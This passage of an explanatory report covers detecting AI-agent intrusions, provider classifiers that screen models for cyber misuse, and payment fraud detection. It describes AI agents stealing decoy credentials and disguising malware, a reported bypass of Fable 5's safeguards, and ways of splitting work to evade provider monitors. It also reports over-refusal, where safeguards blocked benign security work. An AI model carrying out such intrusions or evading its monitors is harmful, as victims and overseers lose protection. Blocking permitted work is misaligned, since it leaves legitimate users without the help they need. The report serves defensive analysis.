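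AI-assisted intruders may also be less noisy than the published cases suggest. Defenders are more likely to discover a noisy intrusion than a quiet one, so most known cases would be noisy even if quiet ones were common. High speed is a useful signal today, but a monitor that relied on it alone could miss quiet intruders now and the more careful ones Google expects.

### File signatures and reused infrastructure

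A file signature is useful as long as attackers keep using the file. The Russian-linked group's agents shortened that period by rebuilding malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic says capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two other ways of defeating signatures. Some malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code to disguise its purpose. One program, for example, checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in force. Other malware queried Google's Gemini model while running to get new ways to disguise its code. Google calls many of these efforts experimental.

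Code can contain signs that AI wrote it. In one of the disguised programs, the model added comments explaining that certain blocks of code were unused. A script for exploiting a previously unknown flaw contained an invented severity score. These details helped Google's analysts recognise AI's involvement, but they are weak evidence of an attack because developers now also use AI to write ordinary software.

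Rebuilding malware works best against products that an attacker can test privately. Anyone can buy an antivirus program and see which files it flags. An attacker outside a company's network would find it much harder to test activity against that company's learned record of normal behaviour. Behavioural monitoring should therefore hold up better than file signatures, although none of these cases measures how much better.

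Lists of known malicious addresses are also becoming less useful. The intruder in the Sysdig case sent requests through a Cloudflare service that runs customers' code from many locations, so blocking those addresses could also block legitimate traffic. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying the agent worked from short-lived environments and used ordinary public web services to relay its instructions.

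Careless attackers still reuse infrastructure. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the public, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. According to TechRadar, researchers uncovered an ARTEX campaign against South Korean banks partly because the attackers had left their files publicly accessible. Address lists can catch operators like these, but they do little against a group that changes its servers for every attack.

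Clark argues that command sequences are becoming less useful for detection because an agent writes new commands to suit each system, whereas a fixed script tends to run the same commands in the same order on every target. Clark recommends looking for what the attacker is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. These actions are harder to disguise, but administrators and backup programs perform them too.

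### Valid logins and ordinary tools

A login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an AI model enters it. AWS reports that in early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker exploited no software flaws and got in through weak passwords and exposed management ports. The main evidence on each firewall might have been a successful login from an unfamiliar address.

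The same is true in cloud systems. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers who used valid AWS credentials with an AI tool derived from ARTEX to explore victims' accounts, permissions and databases. Google's analysts found that North Korean attackers named their access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant many companies use, to avoid suspicion.

An intruder's activity after login can reveal more than the login itself. In a case that Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* attributes to Cloudflare, intruders with a valid token requested about 400 database copies in an hour. Few legitimate users would need that many copies.

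A security director at the data company Cribl makes a similar case in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. Looking up accounts, reading credentials and moving to another machine are each routine, but doing all three within minutes is more suspicious than doing them over several days. The argument is sensible, but the article gives no detection or false positive rates, and a deployment script can also do all three within minutes.

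### Telling AI intruders from people

The best evidence on recognising AI intruders comes from decoys. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder on its decoy server was an autonomous agent. The intruder correctly used one of the server's tools to steal the decoy credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. About a quarter of its actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have worked as fast, but it could not have used tools it was not written for.

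Clark's evidence from the Sysdig case is of a similar kind:

- The intruder guessed the names of database tables that nothing on the server had mentioned.
- A planning note in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands kept their output short and inserted dividers, which would help a program to read the results.
- Later commands used passwords and file locations that earlier ones had revealed.

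Clark admits that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting signs, and bases the conclusion on their appearing together.

Two other groups of researchers got more direct evidence by running decoy AI services. Moses, writing for AWS, reports that ARTEX agents sent requests to such decoys between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that the requests included the agents' working memory from attacks. The security company Symantec captured another agent's full instructions in the same way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. This evidence leaves little doubt that AI was involved, but the method works only when attackers try to run their agents on someone else's AI service, and it does not help a company classify the commands in its own logs.

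There is very little evidence on which to base a detector. AWS's timing analysis covers one session and Clark's covers one intrusion, and neither includes a comparison group of human intruders. Even if the same sign appeared in both cases, the true share of AI intruders who show it could be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. The false positive rate is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much a sign should raise suspicion.

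Even a perfect test for AI would also flag legitimate activity, because companies run their own AI agents. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of intrusions show machine-like timing and that a company's own agents cause 2% of its false alerts. Machine-like timing would then multiply the odds that an alert is real by 40. If the agents caused half of the false alerts, it would multiply the odds by only 1.6. CrowdStrike found that agents already trigger 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity, which suggests that machine-like timing will become a weaker signal.

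Decoys avoid this problem if the company keeps its own agents away from them. If intruding AI agents used the hypothetical company's decoy passwords 60% of the time instead of 30%, precision would rise from about 3% to about 6%. The intruder on the AWS server fell for the decoy almost at once, but one session is too few to estimate how often agents recognise and avoid decoys.

### Attack times and response times

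The times below come from documented cases and cover different parts of an attack, so they are not a ranking. The extortion case, from Anthropic's September report, involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment.

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn agent (Mynavi News) | From examining an application to exploiting an unknown flaw | About 11 minutes |
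| AWS decoy (Computertrends) | The 94 recorded actions | 12.7 minutes |
| Sysdig intrusion (Clark) | From entry to a copied database | 69 minutes |
| Some ARTEX intrusions (Infosecurity Magazine) | From first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Extortion case (Anthropic) | From one stolen token to full control of a cloud environment | About 3 hours |
| Hugging Face (Intelliway) | From entry to full control of servers | 4 hours 53 minutes |

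Google's analysts also found an attacker who went from initial access to control of a victim's whole Windows network within minutes, Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*.

These times are not clearly shorter than the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike measured for criminals in 2025, although some of those attackers may also have used AI. AI may have a bigger effect on how many people can work at this pace and how many targets they can attack at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports CrowdStrike's finding that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

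Defenders are often slower than these attacks. In the database break-in at the Illinois supercomputing centre, an analyst cut off the server nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. The same delay would have been too long in every case in the table except Hugging Face.

Fast attacks also give a monitor less time to gather evidence. An attack that lasts 12.7 minutes falls entirely within one hourly window about four times in five. In those cases, the two-hour rule would never raise an alert, because it needs a second suspicious hour. A team could shorten the windows or combine evidence across machines, but each option needs its own threshold and measurement of false positives.

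### More intrusions and the base rate

AI assistance could also make intrusions more frequent, which would increase precision. With ten intrusions a year instead of one, the hypothetical company's monitor would raise nine real alerts instead of 0.9. It would still raise 8,760 false alerts, so precision would increase only from 0.01% to 0.1%.

A tenfold increase is also more than most of the current evidence suggests. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems on AWS's decoys rose by almost 800% between the first and third quarters of 2026, compared with about 80% for other technology. If the company's intrusions rose by 80%, its precision would be about 0.02%. These figures count attempts, most of which would fail against a well-maintained system. Failed attempts also add to the queue, and they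 already caused 27% of alerts at the supercomputing centre.

More frequent intrusions raise precision more when alerts already have strong evidence behind them. If the company keeps only the alerts that two independent checks confirm, ten intrusions a year raise precision from 45% to 89%.

This matters for automatic responses, which may be the only ones fast enough. At 0.1% precision, disconnecting a machine after every alert would cost about $44 million a year, at $5,000 each time, and avert about $45 million in losses. Investigating every alert first would cost only about $0.4 million, so immediate disconnection would be better only if more than about 96% of investigations came too late. If the company disconnected machines only for alerts that pass both checks, it would wrongly disconnect about one a year. AWS similarly advises companies to start automation with their most reliable detections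 and have people supervise the results, according to Mynavi News.

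## How AI companies monitor their own models for intrusion work

An AI-assisted intrusion also leaves records at the company that runs the model. If an attacker has a hosted model write malware or search a server for passwords, the company receives the request, the model's answer and often the output of the commands. The company can see preparations that never touch the victim's network, but it usually has no record of whether the server's owner agreed to the work.

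### Cheap probes and slower classifiers

The obvious method is to have a second language model read every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested such a system at Anthropic, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. The system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

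A probe needs much less computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. As the model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the text resembles the harmful examples in the probe's training data. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the probe uses 8,000 activations, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 100 billion for the model.

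The probe, a simple weighted sum, makes more mistakes than a language model, so it only selects which exchanges go to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial of this setup on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If that generation was the 2025 system, the new one adds slightly less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

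The system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of traffic, because that is the share it refuses in total, but this figure does not measure how much intrusion work the system misses.

Anthropic uses the same design to look for intrusion work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, together with the company's other documents, describes roughly these steps:

1. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
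2. A separate language model reads the escalated conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
3. If the system blocks a request, a weaker Claude model answers it instead, or the conversation pauses.
4. Later, software and staff look through stored records for misuse that single requests do not reveal. Anthropic can then restrict or ban the account, as it did with the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study.

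Anthropic weighted the classifier's training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible. The second step cannot detect abuse that the probe does not escalate.

### The four categories in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, which are mainly classifiers. Anthropic considers the model too dangerous for general release without them.

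Blocking everything to do with security would also block the people who fix vulnerabilities, so Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security products, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, attacks on passwords, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
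| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

The large fraction blocked in the third row comes from what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", a threshold set low enough that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic knows that the margin contains many harmless requests and blocks them anyway, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

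The margin has a second purpose, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will likely reach only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless.

### How often the safeguards intervene

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News points out that this figure covers every fallback to the weaker model, including correct ones. It also includes fallbacks triggered by biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. False positives for cybersecurity alone must therefore occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic has not said how many fewer.

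A rate per session differs from a rate per request. If each session had 20 requests, and every request independently had the same chance of triggering a block, a 5% session rate would correspond to a block on about 0.26% of requests.

The average does not show the large differences between users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, which implies that the safeguards stopped around 40% of the questions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates too. The checks cover files and search results as well as what the user types, so a document about malware can trigger a fallback even if the question about it is innocent.

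In the categories where its classifiers have the lowest false positive rates, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model has answered. As of September 2026, cybersecurity was not one of those categories, which is weak evidence that its cybersecurity classifiers have a higher false positive rate.

### The June retraining

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

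The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The 5% figure dates from before the retraining, so it may understate how often users encountered a fallback in July.

The extra false positives probably prevented little harm in this case, because several weaker models in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. The retraining may still have been necessary to get the export controls lifted.

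### Complaints from security researchers

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable came out. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that the model rejected anything loosely connected to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another researcher, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had rerouted ordinary work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

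These are individual reports from the first days, so they are not enough to estimate an error rate. But Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign uses, which makes these blocks mistakes by its own definition.

Anthropic had said in advance that the safeguards would be frustrating and stricter than ideal. It accepted this mainly so that it could offer the model's other abilities immediately and narrow the blocks later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He says that if most people weren't being sent back to Opus, Anthropic's weaker model, 5% of the time, they would realistically be using it all the time. This argument is convincing for someone who writes ordinary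 software, but much less so for an incident responder whose requests nearly all fall back to Opus.

The blocks have since become rarer. With version 5.1, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% with version 5.2. A user who saw both reductions would get about a sixth as many blocks as at launch.

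Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. But better classifiers explain only part of the overall fall, because Anthropic also changed what it wanted to block. Since version 5.1, anyone may use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to do.

### Why a fallback is tolerable and a ban would not be

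Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch every malicious session but flag 5% of all sessions. Out of a million sessions, they flag 50,000, of which 100 are malicious. Precision is 0.2%, or 499 false alerts for every real one.

The harm depends on what the company does to those 499 people. If a fallback wastes 50 cents' worth of each person's time, interrupting one malicious session costs about $250. If the company instead banned everyone it flagged, and each wrongful ban did $500 of damage to someone's work, the cost would be about $250,000. A fallback is also easy to undo. The user sees a notice, gets an answer from a capable model, and can switch back to Fable for the next question.

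The mild response also does less to stop attackers. A Fable user flagged on a cybersecurity task can still use Claude Opus 4.8, so the fallback takes away only the difference between the two models. Opus 4.8 is also easier to misuse. In a test reported by SC Media, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not seen successful attacks on its live system for more realistic ones. The result still shows that the assumption that every malicious session is caught is too generous when an attacker keeps trying.

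At the 0.05% refusal rate in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* trial, precision in the example would be 20%, which is still too low for automatic bans.

A ban therefore needs more evidence, and the obvious source is repeated flags on one account. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and the company reviews any account flagged in three consecutive sessions. If false flags were independent, about 124 harmless accounts would be reviewed, and 45% of the reviewed accounts would be malicious.

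But false flags concentrate on people who work in security. Suppose that security professionals hold 1% of accounts and that the classifiers flag 80% of their sessions, while the overall rate stays the same. The rule now selects about 5,100 security professionals, 75 other harmless users and the 100 attackers, so precision falls to about 2%. Because counting flags mostly finds security professionals, someone has to read what an account was doing before the company bans it.

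### Verified access for defenders

If the company knows who the security professionals are, it can judge them by a different standard. In the example, moving all of them into a separate programme would leave 75 harmless flagged accounts and 100 malicious ones, and precision would rise from 2% to 57%. No real programme would enrol every security professional, and an attacker might be admitted, but even partial enrolment could bring a large gain.

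Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Individuals can get only the first tier. For the third, Anthropic and the US government review each new organisation in depth. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations whose main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies, because they might pass the capabilities on.

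Approved members get classifiers that block less, and organisations can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By default, members must also let Anthropic keep their data and have people review automated flags. The programme therefore replaces some blocking in advance with more checking afterwards.

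OpenAI's arrangements are similar. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out cybersecurity content and a slower reasoning model to assess it. It rerouted risky-looking requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives users who verify their identity fuller access for defensive work. Both individuals and companies can apply.

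Google also uses probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for offensive cybersecurity requests. Existing designs that worked on short texts often failed on long ones, a serious weakness because an agent's session can run to many thousands of words. Newer designs and more varied training data helped, and pairing a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy for the computing power used, much as Anthropic found. Separately, Google's threat analysts trace and disable accounts that attackers use. Google's approach to vetted access for defenders is narrower. In 2025, for example, it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research.

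### What a provider cannot see

Anthropic says that for high-risk dual use, the difference between legitimate and harmful work depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request seldom shows either. Legitimate activity also triggers alerts in security centres, but an analyst there can phone a colleague to check. A provider with millions of users can verify some of them in advance but has to guess about the rest.

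An attacker can also divide the work so that no single request or account reveals its purpose. Anthropic reports that outside testers of Fable 5.1 had limited success doing this, though never with that model alone. A provider has to connect records over time to find such cases, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days. That is short for espionage, which went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's cases. By then, a provider that keeps records for 30 days would have deleted about three quarters of the evidence unless it had already opened an investigation. If the attacker uses models from several companies, each company sees only its own part of the work.

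Stolen keys make the identity check unreliable. A program that uses a hosted model usually identifies itself with an API key, a kind of password, and anyone who copies the key looks like its owner. A verified defender's key would be especially valuable to an attacker, because the provider blocks fewer requests made with it.

Anthropic has told members of its Defense tier to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. A key stolen at a random time would still work for three and a half days on average, much longer than most documented AI-assisted attacks took, so ending the use of stored keys should help more than making them expire.

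No provider can monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models that people can download, was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. For work at that level, blocking Fable mainly changes which model an attacker uses.

Provider monitoring matters more for abilities that only the strongest hosted models have, and Anthropic seems to think its own monitoring is not yet good enough. It has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Any advantage from provider monitoring may be temporary. In June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to 12 months. If attackers can run those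 models themselves, victims will have to rely on their own monitors and decoys to detect intrusions.

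## How payment fraud is detected in real time

Banks and payment companies also look for a few attacks among many harmless events. They usually have less than a second to judge a card payment, but for most payments they learn within weeks whether they judged correctly.

### One payment through a detector

Suppose a customer who usually spends about €40 in local shops appears to order a €600 phone from a foreign website at three in the morning. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control that such an order would pass through:

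1. The card company's server checks that the card is active and that the payment is within the balance and spending limit.
2. Blocking rules refuse obvious frauds without looking at the customer's history. One such rule might refuse any payment on an unsecured website.
3. The system works out features from the customer's history, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. Scoring rules written by investigators then look for known patterns, such as two payments on different continents within an hour.
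4. A statistical model trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud from all the features together.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders whose payments look most suspicious, and block the card if there was fraud.

The customer's history matters because €600 is an ordinary price for a phone but 15 times what this customer usually spends. Like streaming monitors, fraud detectors keep running summaries of past activity. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* (Cahill, Lambert and colleagues) describes a summary for telephone accounts that stores how likely each kind of call is on a given account. A separate summary stores how likely each kind is among known fraudulent calls.

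If night-time orders from foreign websites make up 1% of a customer's card payments and 20% of fraudulent ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. Such an order raises the estimated chance that the payment is fraudulent from about 1 in 6,500, the European average for card payments, to about 1 in 330.

The last three layers of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system examine payments that have already gone through, so they mainly protect the customer from the thief's next purchase. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, owned by the payment company Ant International, that scores each payment before deciding whether to allow it. The company allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process. Fetching the histories of the customer, card and device typically takes 50–60 milliseconds, and running the model takes 47 milliseconds on average.

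A bank can then approve the payment, decline it, or challenge it by asking the customer to confirm, for example in a phone app. Confirming takes a real customer a few seconds, but a thief who has only the card number usually cannot do it. Whether the payment is finally labeled as fraud may depend on that response, an investigation, or a dispute the customer files weeks later.

### How common fraud is

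The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish fraud rates for the European Economic Area. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015%. By value the rate was 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment, at €76, was about twice the size of an ordinary one. Fraud rates were higher for remote card payments, which are mostly online purchases, at 0.068% by number and 0.091% by value.

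Suppose a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 genuine payments. The table compares its precision with that of the hypothetical company's monitor at the same rates. Credit transfers are payments from one bank account to another.

| What the detector scores | Base rate | Precision | False alerts for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote card payments | 0.068% | 38% | 1.6 |
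| All card payments | 0.015% | 12% | 7 |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% | About 2% | About 55 |
| The company's machine-hours | 0.0000011% | 0.001% | About 97,000 |

Most card alerts at this setting would be false, so banks have a base-rate problem too. But fraud is about 13,000 times as common among card payments as attacks are among the company's machine-hours. The real gap may be wider, because the European figures include only frauds that went through, while a detector also handles the attempts it stops.

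### What makes payments easier to monitor

Every card payment produces a similar record, with an amount, a time, a card and a merchant, so a detector can learn from billions of comparable cases. It also gets a steady supply of confirmed fraud. At the average fraud rate, a bank that handled one in 10,000 of Europe's card payments would see about 1,700 frauds a year. It would collect the 300 cases needed to test for a 1% miss rate in about nine weeks, while the example company would need 300 years to collect as many.

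The amount at stake in a payment is known before the decision. European card fraud came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or slightly more than one cent per payment. The company's single $5 million intrusion a year averages about six cents per machine-hour, so the company has at least as much to lose per machine-hour scored as Europe does per payment. But Europe's losses are spread over 17 million mostly small frauds, which makes the total fairly predictable.

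Checking a payment is also cheap. If asking a customer to confirm costs 10 cents in delay and lost sales (an invented figure), the check is worth making when the chance of a €76 fraud exceeds 0.13%. If an investigator has to phone the customer at a cost of €5, the chance must exceed 6.6%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 111 million false alerts a year across Europe. Investigators could not phone that many people, but customers can answer automatic messages.

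These advantages are smaller for credit transfers. About 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024 involved thieves tricking customers into making the payment, according to the EBA and ECB. A customer who believes the thief's story will probably confirm the payment, so asking for confirmation is much less useful. The average fraudulent transfer was also much larger, at €2,155.

### Training on rare examples

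Fraud is so rare that a model may learn little about it from ordinary training. One common remedy is undersampling, or discarding most of the genuine payments before training. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained 100 decision trees at a time, each on all the frauds and a different random selection of genuine payments, so the trees together learned from many more genuine payments than any one of them did.

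Alternatives include duplicating the fraud examples, creating artificial ones by blending real ones, and penalising the model more for missing a fraud than for flagging a genuine payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for missed fraud can produce more false alerts than investigators can handle.

Undersampling also makes fraud look far more likely than it is. Dal Pozzolo's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2015), gives a correction. If the training data keep only a share *β* of genuine payments, the odds of fraud in those data are 1/*β* times too high, so the model's odds have to be multiplied by *β*. If the model's output is *q*, the corrected probability is

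*p* = *βq* / (*βq* + 1 − *q*)

To balance fraudulent and genuine card payments in Europe, a training set would keep only about one genuine payment in 6,500. If a model trained on that set gave a payment a 90% probability of fraud, the true probability would be only 0.14%. A bank that took the 90% literally and declined such payments would turn away about 720 genuine ones for every fraud.

The correction does not change the order of the scores, but it is essential for any rule that compares the probability of fraud with the cost of a check. Dal Pozzolo also found no reason to make the two classes exactly equal by default. Discarding data makes the model's estimates less stable, and the benefit of undersampling varies with the data.

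Platt's scaling, another popular correction, fits a logistic curve that converts a model's outputs into probabilities. Phelps and Lizotte (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that it can fail on models trained with undersampling. They say it might be appropriate if it would also have worked on the same model trained without undersampling.

### Late and missing labels

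Investigators give verdicts quickly but review very few payments. For the rest, the company waits for customers to dispute charges, and some customers seldom read their statements. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine. Any fraud that a customer overlooks therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

The quick labels are also unrepresentative, because investigators check only payments that already looked suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of using both kinds of label on about 54 million online payments from 2014 and 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. On an average day, the models performed as follows:

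| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' and late labels in one pool | 25 | 0.91 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Two separate models, with their scores averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| All of the past week's labels, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

Averaging two models worked much better than training one model on the pooled labels, probably because the late labels greatly outnumber the investigators' verdicts in the pool. The averaged models also found more fraudulent cards than the model given every recent label, although that model had the highest AUROC.

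A standard correction for unrepresentative data gives more weight to cases investigators were less likely to choose. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the model trained on investigators' labels, the model found 26 fraudulent cards instead of 32. They think the correction failed because investigators are most likely to choose the riskiest payments, so it gave the least weight to the examples most like fraud.

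Checking payments at random would avoid the bias, but checking 100 a day would turn up a fraud only about once every four days. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) examines more selective ways to choose payments that would help the model learn. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to such checks, since each one takes time away from a riskier payment.

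Declined payments are even harder to label. Nobody disputes a charge that never happened, so the company may not find out whether it stopped a thief or a customer. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in the first eight weeks of a live test by letting three models score payments without acting on the scores. This let them compare each score with what happened, but they gave up the chance to stop some frauds.

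### Changing customers and adaptive thieves

Fraud models are also subject to drift, because customers spend differently during holidays and thieves look for new methods. The table above gives a rough idea of how much drift reduces detection. A model trained on the latest week's labels found 30 fraudulent cards a day, compared with 25 for a similar model whose labels were a week old.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also created sudden changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the model trained on late labels and by 7.7% for the averaged pair. Investigators' verdicts from the past few days helped the pair adapt.

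Precision can change with the number of fraudulent cards as well as with drift. It was highest in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, as expected from Bayes' theorem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each day's precision by the highest precision possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, precision is 40%, but no detector could have exceeded 50%, so the adjusted score is 80%.

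Thieves also respond to detectors. In one case Han and colleagues describe, the system rejected a payment and the thief tried another card from the same device. After a second rejection, the thief changed the card and the device but kept the internet address. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. Other thieves build up a history of routine payments before committing fraud, much as an intruder might slowly poison a monitor's baseline. Cahill and colleagues found that sophisticated telephone fraudsters expected fixed thresholds and kept their activity on each account below them.

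### Large models trained on payment histories

Payment companies now train large models on customers' payment histories, much as language models are trained on text. Visa's model, which Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) present in *TREASURE*, learns to predict the amount, merchant and other details of a card's next payment. This training needs no fraud labels, so the model can learn from every payment. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, and scoring all of them for each prediction would take too much memory, so during training the model compares the correct merchant with a random sample of others.

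Yeh and colleagues say their model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's existing systems. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, reports a 22% improvement on what it calls a business-critical measure. Both figures are Visa's own, and relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting levels. *TransactionGPT* also reports that its model was faster and more accurate than language models adapted to the same data, because payment records are mostly numbers and codes.

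The online bank Revolut has trained a similar model on 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026). Revolut uses it for fraud detection, credit scoring and other tasks.

Han and colleagues report that Ant's model has about 7 billion parameters and also uses links between customers. From June to October 2026, Ant randomly assigned payments to this model or one of two older ones. In the first eight weeks, when none of the models intervened, the 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud. The older models' top 0.5% contained 7.4% and 16.5%.

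In the second stage, each model could act on 0.5% of payments. The value of disputed charges was 28% lower with the new model than with the weakest one. This drop is plausible, because stopping 29.8% of frauds instead of 7.4% would leave about 24% fewer frauds. Ant stopped counting disputes 11 days after the test ended, so it probably missed some, but random assignment should have made this affect all three models about equally.

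Even the new model would have missed about 70% of fraud at that limit, and most of the payments it acted on were probably genuine. If fraud were as common at Ant as in European remote card payments, only about 4% of the payments the model acted on would have been fraudulent. Acting on so many genuine payments can still be worthwhile if the action is mild, such as asking the customer to confirm the payment.

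The model looked much better on IBM's synthetic card-payment data, where the 0.5% of payments it ranked most suspicious contained 83% of the fraud.

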